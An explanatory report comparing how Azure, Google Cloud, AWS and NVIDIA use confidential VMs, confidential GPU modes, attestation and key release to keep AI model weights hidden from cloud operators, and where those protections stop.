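# How cloud vendors market confidential GPUs and enclaves for protecting model weights

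## How can a rented server hide model weights from its owner?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run software on someone else's machine while keeping the machine's owner from reading or altering the software. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell it on servers built from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips. Amazon Web Services makes a similar promise based on its own hardware, the Nitro System. Some customers own AI models and worry most about their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

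Ordinary encryption protects model weights only while they are stored or sent. A developer can encrypt the weights file before uploading it, as well as the network connection that carries it. But the chips can't compute with encrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer its first request. From then on, the weights are unencrypted in memory, where the operator (the cloud company, its staff and its management software) can reach them. The most direct route is through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines (VMs) and can normally read the memory of each. The GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, is just as exposed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a GPU is in its normal mode, an administrator on the host can freely read and change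 its control registers and memory.

A thief has plenty of time to steal a model's weights while the model is serving users. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that serving software loads the weights into GPU memory once, at startup, and leaves them there unchanged, possibly for millions of requests. The common frameworks also store the weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of the memory could work out the layers and their shapes without other information.

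### What the processor protects

Chipmakers address this with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says a TEE must provide encrypted memory whose keys the host never holds, tamper detection, and a signed record of the loaded software that an outsider can check. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential VM.

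A TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, which is everything the customer must trust for the protection to hold, but does not eliminate it. For a confidential VM with a GPU, the base still includes the CPU and GPU, their makers' firmware, the keys those makers use to vouch for their chips, and all the software the customer runs inside the VM. It no longer includes the hypervisor, the host operating system or the operator's administrators. Customers can easily overlook their own software, but NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a reference design from March 2026, warns that verified code can still have vulnerabilities. A vulnerable serving program can leak weights even from inside a TEE.

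AMD's current technology for confidential VMs is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. They are built differently but do much the same job. Each confidential VM gets its own temporary key. Gu and colleagues describe an encryption engine in the memory controller, on the processor die, that encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The hypervisor has no copy of the key, so an operator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext.

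The hypervisor still runs the machine, though. It controls when the VM gets processor time, carries its network and disk traffic, and can stop it at any moment. The VM also has to share some of its memory, because network cards and disks cannot read the private part. The operator can read anything the VM puts in the shared part unencrypted.

When the VM starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it (a "measurement") and signs the result with a key that chains back to the manufacturer. This signed report, called an attestation, lets a remote party check which hardware and software are running. Anyone who knows the expected hash can tell whether the operator loaded a modified kernel. The hash covers only the software as loaded at launch, so it can't show whether an attacker later exploits a bug in that software.

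AMD's older SEV encrypts memory but does not protect its integrity. A malicious hypervisor cannot read a page of the VM's memory, but it can overwrite the page or restore an earlier copy, and the VM will keep running with the wrong contents. SEV-SNP prevents this. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists SEV as the minimum for an AMD server with a confidential GPU and recommends SEV-SNP for that reason, but elsewhere it treats SEV-SNP as the requirement. A model owner who rents an AMD machine should therefore check which of the two the machine has.

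### The path to the GPU

A confidential VM alone is of little use for a large model, because the weights have to reach a GPU over a PCIe connection that the CPU doesn't protect. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first commercial GPU line to extend the TEE from the CPU to the GPU.

A setting stored on the GPU makes it boot in confidential mode at the next reset. In this mode, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed and puts most of its memory behind a firewall that blocks the host. Gu and colleagues tested part of this on an H100 by reading every register position that the host can address, about 4.2 million of them. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned something else. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, and the researchers ask it to.

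Next, NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU's firmware. This lets the two establish a shared secret even if others can listen to the exchange. The driver and the GPU derive all their session keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, 32 of which belong to the engines that copy data in bulk.

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights in chunks inside the VM and writes the ciphertext to a "bounce buffer", which is shared memory that the GPU can reach. A copy engine on the GPU fetches each chunk and decrypts it behind the firewall. The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone has changed the data. Both ends also advance a counter with every message, so a recorded message is rejected if someone sends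 it again. An operator can read the bounce buffer but will find only ciphertext.

Outsiders can only partly confirm that weights are encrypted on their way to the GPU. The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose central components are closed source. Gu and colleagues observed CUDA fetching the relevant keys but had to infer the rest. There is some more direct evidence for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to the CPU and recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption routine during the transfer, covering 8.44 GiB. Loading weights moves data in the other direction, but the result makes it unlikely that bulk data crosses unencrypted.

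The metadata around the data is less well hidden. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves queue positions and sequence numbers readable in shared memory. How long some transfers take also depends on their size. An operator could use this information to track the timing of the work, and might be able to repeat or drop some commands. The researchers do not report that any of this exposed weights.

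Blackwell hardware can in principle encrypt the PCIe link directly instead of using the bounce buffer, if the CPU supports it. According to Gu and colleagues, both generations still used the buffer as of NVIDIA's driver version 590.

### GPU memory and the links between GPUs

An H100 holds the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The firewall controls who can reach them. A thief would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks of this kind from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues think such an attack would probably ruin the chip.

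Published accounts contradict each other on whether Blackwell GPUs keep weights encrypted in memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell both control access to the memory but leave its contents in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and state that they took the security guarantee as given and measured only its effect on speed. Jain and colleagues infer their claim from the GPU's design, arguing that it reads the weights at every step and that decrypting them each time would slow it down too much.

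NVIDIA's documents do not fully settle the question of GPU memory encryption. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. Memory encryption is therefore feasible on at least one Blackwell product, which weakens the argument from design. The entry for the B200, the data-centre chip, is nearly identical but omits that statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories" but do not specify which GPUs they mean.

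Most likely, the B200 relies on access control, as Hopper does, and NVIDIA added memory encryption where a probe could more easily reach the wires. This is an inference from what NVIDIA has not said. Until NVIDIA publishes a clear statement, a model owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted inside a B200.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On Hopper, the multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts data passing between CPU and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM, so no other customer shares the links. Someone who could tap the links or switches could still read the data.

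Blackwell has dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption, but software support came later. The August 2025 release allowed only one B200 per confidential VM. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the feature for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

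With Rubin, the next generation, the protected unit grows from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The trade publication StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus. NVIDIA also promises to protect GPU memory, but doesn't specify whether that means encryption or access control. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

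### Releasing the key

These measures protect weights already inside the TEE. The model owner still needs to get them there without giving the operator the key, and to verify that the TEE is real, because an operator could set up an ordinary VM and call it confidential.

A verifier therefore has to check the GPU as well as the CPU. NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each chip at manufacture. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which it then uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records of its firmware and settings. The verifier traces the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after these checks.

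Attested key release ties the decryption key to the result: a key service hands over the key only after the attestation reports have passed. NVIDIA's March 2026 design shows how the pieces fit together. The company wrote it mainly for businesses that run another firm's model in their own data centres, but the roles are the same when a cloud company is the operator. A deployment goes roughly like this:

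1. The model owner encrypts the weights on its own computers, uploads the encrypted file and leaves the key with a key service, which NVIDIA calls a key broker. The operator sees a very large file of ciphertext, and can guess the size of the model from it.

2. The operator starts a confidential VM and attaches a GPU in confidential mode, while the CPU measures the VM's starting software. The operator knows which server this is and how much memory and how many GPUs the VM has. The VM holds no secrets yet.

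3. A small program inside the VM contacts the key broker, collects a signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU, and sends both. The operator carries this traffic and can block it. Reading the reports would reveal only hashes, version numbers and certificates, and changing them would break the signatures.

4. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with known-good values and can pass them on to NVIDIA's or Intel's own verification services. The operator sees nothing of this if the services run elsewhere. If it has tampered with the VM's software or left the GPU in debugging mode, the check fails here and the key stays where it is.

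5. If both reports pass, the broker issues a token. The program in the VM exchanges the token for the key, which travels over a secure channel that ends inside the VM. The operator sees an encrypted message go by.

6. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again under the session keys and sends them through the bounce buffer to the GPU, which decrypts them behind its firewall. The operator sees ciphertext in the server's memory and in the buffer, and can observe how much data moves and when.

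7. The model answers requests. The operator can still see the unencrypted bookkeeping, and it can shut the VM down whenever it likes. Doing so destroys the memory keys and yields no weights. NVIDIA (2025) adds in its operations guide that the GPU accepts no new session until a reset has wiped it.

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the first general release of this software stack, version 1.0.0, came out in May 2026. Its components are open source except the vault that stores the keys.

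The procedure protects the weights only if the operator does not control the key service. An operator that ran both the server and the service could approve a rigged machine or take the key, whatever the signed reports showed.

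## What do Microsoft and Google promise model owners, and on which machines?

Microsoft and Google both rent machines that protect weights in roughly this way. Their standard products have one GPU each, which is not enough for the largest models. In October 2026, NVIDIA launched an option for those models in which the model owner takes over a whole server. Google is also extending NVIDIA's protections to one of its larger machines.

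### One GPU on Azure

Microsoft's product is a virtual machine called the NCCads H100 v5. A preview began in November 2023, and *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) announced the full release in September 2024, in one US region and one European region. The product pairs a confidential VM, running on an AMD processor and protected by SEV-SNP, with a single H100 GPU. Microsoft lists 94 GB of GPU memory, 40 processor cores and 320 GiB of system memory.

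Microsoft says that the TEE spans the VM and the GPU, "enabling secure offload of data, models and computation to the GPU", and that approved operating systems support isolation from the underlying cloud infrastructure. Hande adds that the machine protects code and data "throughout their lifecycle". Neither the launch post nor the machine's documentation uses the word "weights" or describes what Microsoft's administrators can see. A model owner can reasonably take "models" to include weights, but the stronger claim that the operator cannot read them appears in AMD's and NVIDIA's descriptions of their chips, not in Microsoft's description of the machine.

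Hande recommends the machine for "small-to-medium sized models". The examples include OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2.

The NCCads H100 v5 also needs more upkeep than an ordinary machine. Cloud companies usually service a physical server by moving its running VMs to another server (live migration) or by briefly pausing the VMs while their memory stays in place. Microsoft supports neither on this machine. If maintenance forces a restart, the new VM has to pass attestation, fetch the key and load the weights again, so the key service must be available then. Microsoft leaves customers to arrange backup machines.

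As of March 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed the NCCads H100 v5 as its only confidential GPU machine. Customers can't resize the VM and have no larger one to move to.

### Google's two GPU machines

Google sells two confidential machines with GPUs. The A3 High has one H100 and uses Intel TDX. The G4 has one RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, and uses AMD SEV. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) write for Google that customers can run and fine-tune models with "enforceable privacy guarantees". They suggest the G4 for "highly restricted data, sensitive models, or private prompts". Like Microsoft, they mention models but not weights.

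A developer could use a confidential A3 High for a test or an overnight job, but it is a poor fit for a public service that has to run all the time. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential GPUs on TDX as generally available, but *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists only two ways to rent one. "Spot" machines are spare capacity that Google can take back at any time. With "flex-start", the customer waits for a machine to become free and can keep it for at most seven days. Customers cannot reserve one in advance. As of October 2026, *Supported configurations* listed only three zones with the confidential A3 High, one each in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio.

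The G4 is much easier to get. Google announced a preview in June 2026, and by October its documentation listed 36 zones for it. Customers can rent a G4 on demand or reserve one, and they pay an extra licence fee for NVIDIA's confidential computing software.

The G4 is easier to rent than the A3 High, but its processor protection is weaker because plain SEV lacks SEV-SNP's defence against tampering by the hypervisor. Google offers SEV-SNP only on a machine type that cannot take a GPU. The G4's encrypted GPU memory traffic is an advantage over the H100, but the A3 High is still the better choice for a model owner who wants protection from Google itself, because an operator can attack through its hypervisor far more easily than by probing memory chips.

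It is also less clear how a G4 proves what it is running. Lugani and Narjala quote a customer, the head of the software company Vertebrae, who says that his product needs hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU and that Google's machine meets this need. Google's documentation describes operating systems for TDX and SEV-SNP as supporting "isolation and attestation" but omits that phrase for those that support SEV, though it implies elsewhere that SEV has some form of attestation. Before releasing a key to a G4, a model owner should find out who signs the report about the CPU.

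Google does not support live migration for either machine, and customers cannot link them into clusters for work that spans several servers. Customers also cannot attach TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to any confidential VM, so a developer whose software runs on TPUs would have to move it to NVIDIA hardware first.

After renting the right machine, the customer still has to finish setting up the GPU's protection. Under Google's instructions, the customer installs NVIDIA's driver, switches on the Linux kernel's encryption functions, changes a driver setting to allow a secure connection to the GPU, and restarts the machine. A customer who skips a step may have a confidential VM with an unprotected path to the GPU, which is another reason to check the GPU's attestation before sending it any weights.

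### Confidential Space

Google has a separate product, Confidential Space, for cases where the model owner and the data owner do not trust each other. Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's model on its medical scans, but the company does not want to hand over its weights and the hospital does not want to hand over its patients' records. Both can put their material into one TEE, where an agreed program runs the model on the scans. Lugani and Narjala say that the participants do not reveal their data to each other or to Google, and that only the authorised program can use the data, after the program has passed attestation.

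Google says the design removes the "workload operator" from the trust boundary. The term refers to whoever starts and manages the program, typically one of the participants, and not to Google as the owner of the machine. A model owner can therefore let a business partner run the program without giving the partner access to the weights.

Google made Confidential Space with H100 GPUs generally available in June 2026. In Google's announcement, Adi Hirschtein of Duality, which builds tools for analysing encrypted data, says the service keeps "data and models protected throughout processing". Of the customers Google quotes, he mentions protecting models most clearly, though he is also promoting his own company's product.

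At the same time, Google made Intel Trust Authority generally available as a verifier for Confidential Space. This lets Intel, instead of Google, check the attestation before a key is released, but the model owner still has to keep the key out of Google's reach.

### How large a model fits on one GPU?

A model with 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 397 GB of memory for the weights alone. Azure's H100 has 94 GB, so the weights would fill more than four of these GPUs. Five would provide 470 GB, leaving 73 GB. A running model needs some of that space for intermediate results, including a record of what it has already processed in each conversation, which grows with the number of users and the length of their texts.

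Developers can choose how precisely to store each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the same model needs 794 GB, or nine of Azure's GPUs. At half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, it needs about 199 GB, or three GPUs. The model doesn't fit on either of Google's single GPUs, since the H100 in the A3 High has 80 GB and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB.

One confidential GPU on Azure can therefore hold at most about 94 billion parameters at one byte each, and fewer in practice because of the working memory. Whisper fits easily, since its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. But Lohmeyer (2025), a Google vice president, wrote that models were moving from billions to trillions of parameters, and one trillion parameters at one byte each would need 11 of Azure's GPUs.

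The workarounds are slow. The Azure VM's ordinary memory and GPU memory add up to about 438 GB, so the 397 GB model would just about fit if most of it stayed outside the GPU. The GPU would then have to fetch weights repeatedly through the encrypted bounce buffer while answering. An owner could also try to split the model across several VMs on Azure, but not on Google, which rules out such clusters. The Azure VMs' network connections carry up to 40 gigabits, or 5 gigabytes, per second, far less than the direct links between GPUs in one server. The owner would also have to encrypt that traffic.

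The one-GPU limit comes from what the cloud companies sell, since NVIDIA already supports confidential computing across eight B200 or B300 GPUs in one server. For now, a model owner who rents a standard machine can protect a small or specialised model, but not a very large one, which is likely to be the more valuable target.

### Renting the whole server

NVIDIA offers Confidential Bare Metal. "Bare metal" means the customer rents a complete physical server and installs the operating system itself, with no cloud company's hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA says AI labs and other model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, NVIDIA launched the service on October 21, 2026 for developers of frontier models who want to use other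 companies' servers. The report lists the service's protections as hardware isolation, attestation and access control.

With this arrangement, the processor no longer has to shut out an operator's hypervisor, because the server doesn't have one. The model owner's staff run everything from the operating system up, and no other customer shares the server. But all of that software joins the trusted computing base, so the owner has to secure and update a whole server instead of just a VM.

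The provider still owns the building and the hardware, and it had physical access to the server before the model owner began using it. It could have changed the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. The model owner therefore needs attestation that begins with the firmware and covers every step up to the program that loads the weights.

A similar product from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, suggests which parts of the server the provider still controls. Lambda says that customers of its Bare Metal Instances get direct access to the processor, memory and GPUs, and can check the whole software stack using the server's TPM, a security chip that records what software the server has started. But the server also contains a DPU, a network card with its own processor, which Lambda sets up so that the customer's operating system can't get into it. This protects the provider's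 network from the customer, but it also means that a model owner's software has to keep the weights away from a small computer inside the server that someone else controls.

Google's machine for this is the A4X Max, which Lohmeyer announced in October 2025. It uses NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. CloudPrice's *a4x-maxgpu-4g-metal*, a page from an independent price tracker, lists one A4X Max server as a bare-metal machine with four GPUs and 1,116 GB of GPU memory. At one byte per parameter, the 397-billion-parameter model would take up just over a third of that memory, and a trillion-parameter model would fit with about 116 GB to spare.

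The server's main processor is NVIDIA's Grace, so neither AMD's SEV-SNP nor Intel's TDX can protect the server's ordinary memory. NVIDIA's product page says that the provider is outside the trusted boundary, but doesn't explain what replaces those two technologies on a Grace server. Model owners have reason to ask, because the weights pass through the server's ordinary memory on their way to the GPU.

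Sina reports that Google is extending its support for NVIDIA's confidential computing to the A4X Max, but doesn't say when customers will be able to use it. The A4X Max is already in commercial use, but its confidential mode is not in Google's October 2026 list of supported configurations. That list covers virtual machines, so it might never include the A4X Max, which is bare-metal. Sina also lists Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, without specifying which Azure machines.

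| Machine | Processor protection | GPU memory | Status in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | AMD SEV-SNP | 94 GB (one H100) | For rent since September 2024 |
| Google A3 High | Intel TDX | 80 GB (one H100) | For rent in three zones, as spot or flex-start only |
| Google G4 | AMD SEV | 96 GB (one RTX PRO 6000) | In preview in June 2026; 36 zones listed by October |
| Google A4X Max | Not explained (NVIDIA Grace processor) | 1,116 GB (four GB300 GPUs) | Support announced October 2026; no rental date found |

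### Who uses these products, and to protect what?

The best-known customers use confidential GPUs mainly to protect the data that people send to a model. OpenAI is the most prominent name in Microsoft's launch post, where its head of security, Matthew Knight, says the company worked with Azure to "validate and test" confidential inference for Whisper, meaning that the model transcribes speech inside a TEE. He does not say what OpenAI wanted to protect, but it was more likely the recordings than the weights, which OpenAI has published. Knight describes a test and does not mention using the machines for ChatGPT or any other large model.

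The other customers in that post also talk about data. Royal Bank of Canada wants to protect customer data inside GPUs, and the security company F5 wants to keep the data its models analyse confidential. None of them mentions keeping its own weights from Microsoft.

Apple's use is much larger. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need more computing power than an Apple device has, and in 2026 Apple began extending it from its own data centres to Google Cloud. NVIDIA says the Blackwell GPUs there ensure that nobody, including the people who built the system, can look at users' data or conversations. That promise is about user data, and hiding the models' weights from Google is unlikely to be the main aim, because Google helped Apple build the models that run there.

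Apple also uses hardware that other customers can't simply order. Lugani and Narjala say Apple's service on Google Cloud combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs and runs on open-source host software that Apple and Google developed together. Google's list of confidential VMs has no machine that combines TDX with Blackwell GPUs. Apple's deployment shows that Google can run confidential Blackwell GPUs for a very large customer, but a smaller model owner can't assume it will get the same arrangement.

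Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, runs its own models for business customers in a product called Model Vault. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that since September 2026 Model Vault has been able to run on confidential VMs with TDX or SEV-SNP, connected to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can see customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a check for each request or only when the machine starts. The same hardware should also hide Cohere's weights from the cloud company, but Cohere markets the product as protecting customers' data.

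Sina reports that Cohere also plans to use Confidential Bare Metal for Model Vault. This would protect Cohere well from the cloud company, but it would give Cohere control of the whole server. Customers would then need another way to confirm that Cohere can't read their data. Cohere plans to publish its serving software as open source, which would help if attestation shows that the server is running only that software.

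Two of the cases on NVIDIA's product page are explicitly about protecting weights, and in both the model runs on a business's own premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted while the models run in customers' data centres. Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect "proprietary model weights and enterprise data" on Dell's systems. SpaceXAI is the closest example of a leading developer using confidential GPUs to protect its weights, but NVIDIA does not say which models SpaceXAI protects this way or how widely.

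As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it relies on confidential GPUs rented from Microsoft or Google to protect the weights of its main models. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding work, including work for ChatGPT, on Google's A4X Max and the older A4X, but it presents this as an example of large-scale computing, not confidential computing.

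## What does AWS mean by "no operator access"?

AWS says there is no mechanism for any of its operators to access a virtual machine that runs on its Nitro System, or "data that customers send to a machine learning (ML) accelerator or GPU". The Nitro System is the hardware and hypervisor under every type of virtual machine AWS has launched since early 2018. AWS makes this promise for all of them rather than selling a separate confidential machine for AI models. Its white paper on the design says more specifically that no person or system can log in to the physical server (the "host"), access the memory of a customer's machine, or access customer data on encrypted disks.

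AWS also mentions model weights by name, which Microsoft and Google do not do for their confidential machines. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* quotes an April 2024 statement in which AWS applied the promise to all Nitro machines, including those with Amazon's own AI chips (Inferentia and Trainium) and four families with NVIDIA GPUs (P4, P5, G5 and G6). AWS has since added Blackwell machines, including the P6e-GB200, which it designed for the largest models. The promise therefore covers models far too big for the single confidential GPUs that Azure and Google offer.

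### How the Nitro System keeps staff out

Ordinary hypervisors give administrators full access to the server. AWS removed most of the reasons for an administrator to need that access. An AWS server has a main board, which holds the processors and memory customers use, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are themselves small computers. The cards run the network and storage connections and receive AWS's instructions to start or stop a customer's machine. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the cards as physically separate from the main board.

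The second component, the Nitro Security Chip, checks the system as it starts and protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes. The third, the Nitro Hypervisor, does little more than divide the processors and memory between customers. Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, says in the slide deck *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the hypervisor has no shell, remote login or debugging interface, so staff have no way to enter commands.

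AWS staff do maintenance through a fixed set of administrative commands (APIs). Each command requires authentication and authorisation and leaves a log entry, and AWS says none can read customer data.

For machines with GPUs, AWS's *Confidential computing* explains that the hypervisor connects the customer's machine directly to the GPU, so the two exchange data without passing it through the hypervisor. The post does not mention encrypting this connection, and in 2024 AWS was still planning to extend Nitro's encryption to GPUs.

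### Trusting the hypervisor

A confidential VM is meant to keep weights safe even from a malicious hypervisor. On AWS, the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, along with the cards, the security chip and the process AWS uses to write and install their software. When AWS says there is "no mechanism", it means it has not built a way in. The company could still build one, and customers have to rely on its design, its auditors and its contract for assurance that it hasn't.

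AWS argues that this approach already delivers what most customers want from confidential computing. It uses the term both for protecting customers' code and data from the cloud operator and for letting customers protect sensitive material from their own staff and software, or from partners they don't fully trust. AWS considers the first more important and says Nitro provides it by default, with no changes to the customer's code. The second requires extra tools.

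An obvious objection is that AWS is vouching for itself. Wilson writes that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", and Azure and Google customers also have to trust AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. But those chipmakers don't run the servers. To copy weights from a working confidential VM, Microsoft would need a flaw in another company's chip or that company's help. On AWS, the company that runs the servers, and so could copy the weights, also designed the protection against copying them.

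AWS uses AMD's SEV-SNP only as a secondary protection. Its newer processors encrypt all memory, which AWS describes as an extra defence against physical attacks, and each machine with SEV-SNP enabled gets its own key. SEV-SNP alone would not protect weights on a GPU, which would also have to run in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

AWS does not appear to offer that mode. Its list of confidential computing features doesn't include it, and Sina's October 2026 report does not name AWS among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. A model owner who wants the chipmakers' protection for a GPU therefore has to run the model outside AWS.

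### What the contract promises

AWS promises "no operator access" in its Service Terms, which apply to all its customers. In the May 2026 version, AWS (2026) states that "AWS personnel do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro machines. It adds that staff have "no technical means or APIs" for reading, copying, extracting or modifying that content, and that AWS always logs access to administrative commands.

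The clause covers disks only if they are encrypted, so it doesn't apply to weights stored on an unencrypted disk. It doesn't mention GPUs. AWS staff have described the GPU as inside the protected boundary of the rented machine, so the clause probably covers it, but the owner of valuable weights should ask AWS to confirm that in writing.

Other parts of the terms also limit the promise. AWS provides preview products "as is" and advises against using them for sensitive data. It also excludes Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in a customer's own building, from any commitment that depends on AWS's control of physical security.

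A contract gives the model owner a legal claim after a breach, but it can't bring back copied weights. The Nitro clause doesn't specify any compensation. The owner might never find out about a breach, because AWS keeps the logs of its staff's commands and the terms make customers waive any right of physical access to the servers.

AWS separately promises not to use customers' content to compete with them. This matters to AI developers because Amazon builds models too.

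### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review its claims. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the resulting report, found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims.

The review covered seven claims. The first four are that staff cannot log in to the host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, that staff cannot read content on the machine's local storage or encrypted disks, and that they cannot read encrypted data on the network. The next two are that administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation, and that AWS always logs their use. The last is that hosts run only tested and signed software, which an authorised deployment service must install.

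Redford and Kuan concluded that even a malicious employee with operator or Nitro developer access could not slip unauthorised functions into the system. They also found that limits on each operator's commands would keep the damage from abuse to about that of a small hardware failure. This is the most useful finding for a model owner because, if they are right, a single bribed or disgruntled employee should not be able to steal weights through the management system.

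NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design, mostly by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's documents. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine the code in depth. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, their firmware and physical security. Redford and Kuan write that they can't confirm whether AWS's information was accurate or whether the real system matches the design.

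They also give no assurance about changes AWS might later make to the system, whether by its management's choice or under a government order. None of the seven claims mentions GPUs, and the review predates AWS's Blackwell machines.

AWS describes the review more confidently. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori writes for AWS that NCC Group "affirmed our claims". He links to the report, but his post doesn't mention that nobody tested the system.

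### What the proof covers

AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about one part of the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This small component controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of customers' machines, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. It manages the tables that determine which physical memory each machine can reach. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in 2026.

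AWS wrote the engine in Rust and verified it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, up from 260,000 in AWS's first announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*. The proof covers every possible sequence of the operations it includes, whereas testing can try only some of the situations a hypervisor might face.

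The proof shows that the verified operations meet their specification, always finish, and never crash or access memory incorrectly. It also shows confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality here means that if two states of the system differ only in one customer's private data, an observer of the system's actions cannot tell them apart, except through information the specification allows the system to reveal. Integrity means that operations on one customer's machine cannot change the private state of another.

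In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, another AWS vice president, writes that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The proof also doesn't yet cover the whole engine. It covers the main operations for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but Chong and colleagues list PCI device management as future work. GPUs are normally PCI devices, so the missing parts include the one a GPU machine would need most.

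The engine is not yet on the machines that matter for large models. Saidi says it runs on all machines with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. Futurum Group's *AWS Graviton5 Reframes the CPU as Agentic AI Infrastructure* lists two Graviton5 machine families on sale, the M9g and M9gd, and neither has GPUs or Trainium chips. In December 2025, AWS announced plans for two more in 2026, the C9g for heavy computing and the R9g for memory-intensive programs, according to Converge Digest.

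Even on those machines, the proof makes accidental security flaws in the engine much less likely, but customers still have to trust AWS to run the code it verified and not install different software. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would also let them check the specification.

### Enclaves and attestation

AWS introduced Nitro Enclaves in 2020 to provide the second kind of protection it means by confidential computing. An enclave is a small virtual machine that uses some of the processor cores and memory of the customer's main machine. It has no permanent storage or login, and it can communicate only with the main machine. Even the main machine's administrator cannot see inside it.

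An enclave can prove what software it is running. The Nitro hypervisor signs a report with hashes of that software, and AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can release a decryption key only if the hashes match those the customer approved. The customer still has to program the enclave carefully. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, warns that attackers can target an enclave from the main machine.

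Enclaves suit small jobs, such as handling keys or payment data, but they can't hold a large model on a GPU by themselves. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* (2025) explains that the hypervisor gives an enclave isolated processor cores and memory. A machine with GPUs or Trainium chips can host an enclave, but those chips stay with the main machine. To use them, the enclave would have to pass the weights back to that machine.

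In 2024, AWS and NVIDIA announced a way around this for the GB200, a Blackwell chip. According to MESA (2024), the enclave would send the decryption key directly to the GB200 without exposing the key to the main machine or AWS's staff. AWS now rents out GB200 machines, but they are not on its December 2025 list of machines that can host enclaves, which appears in draft documentation for its European cloud.

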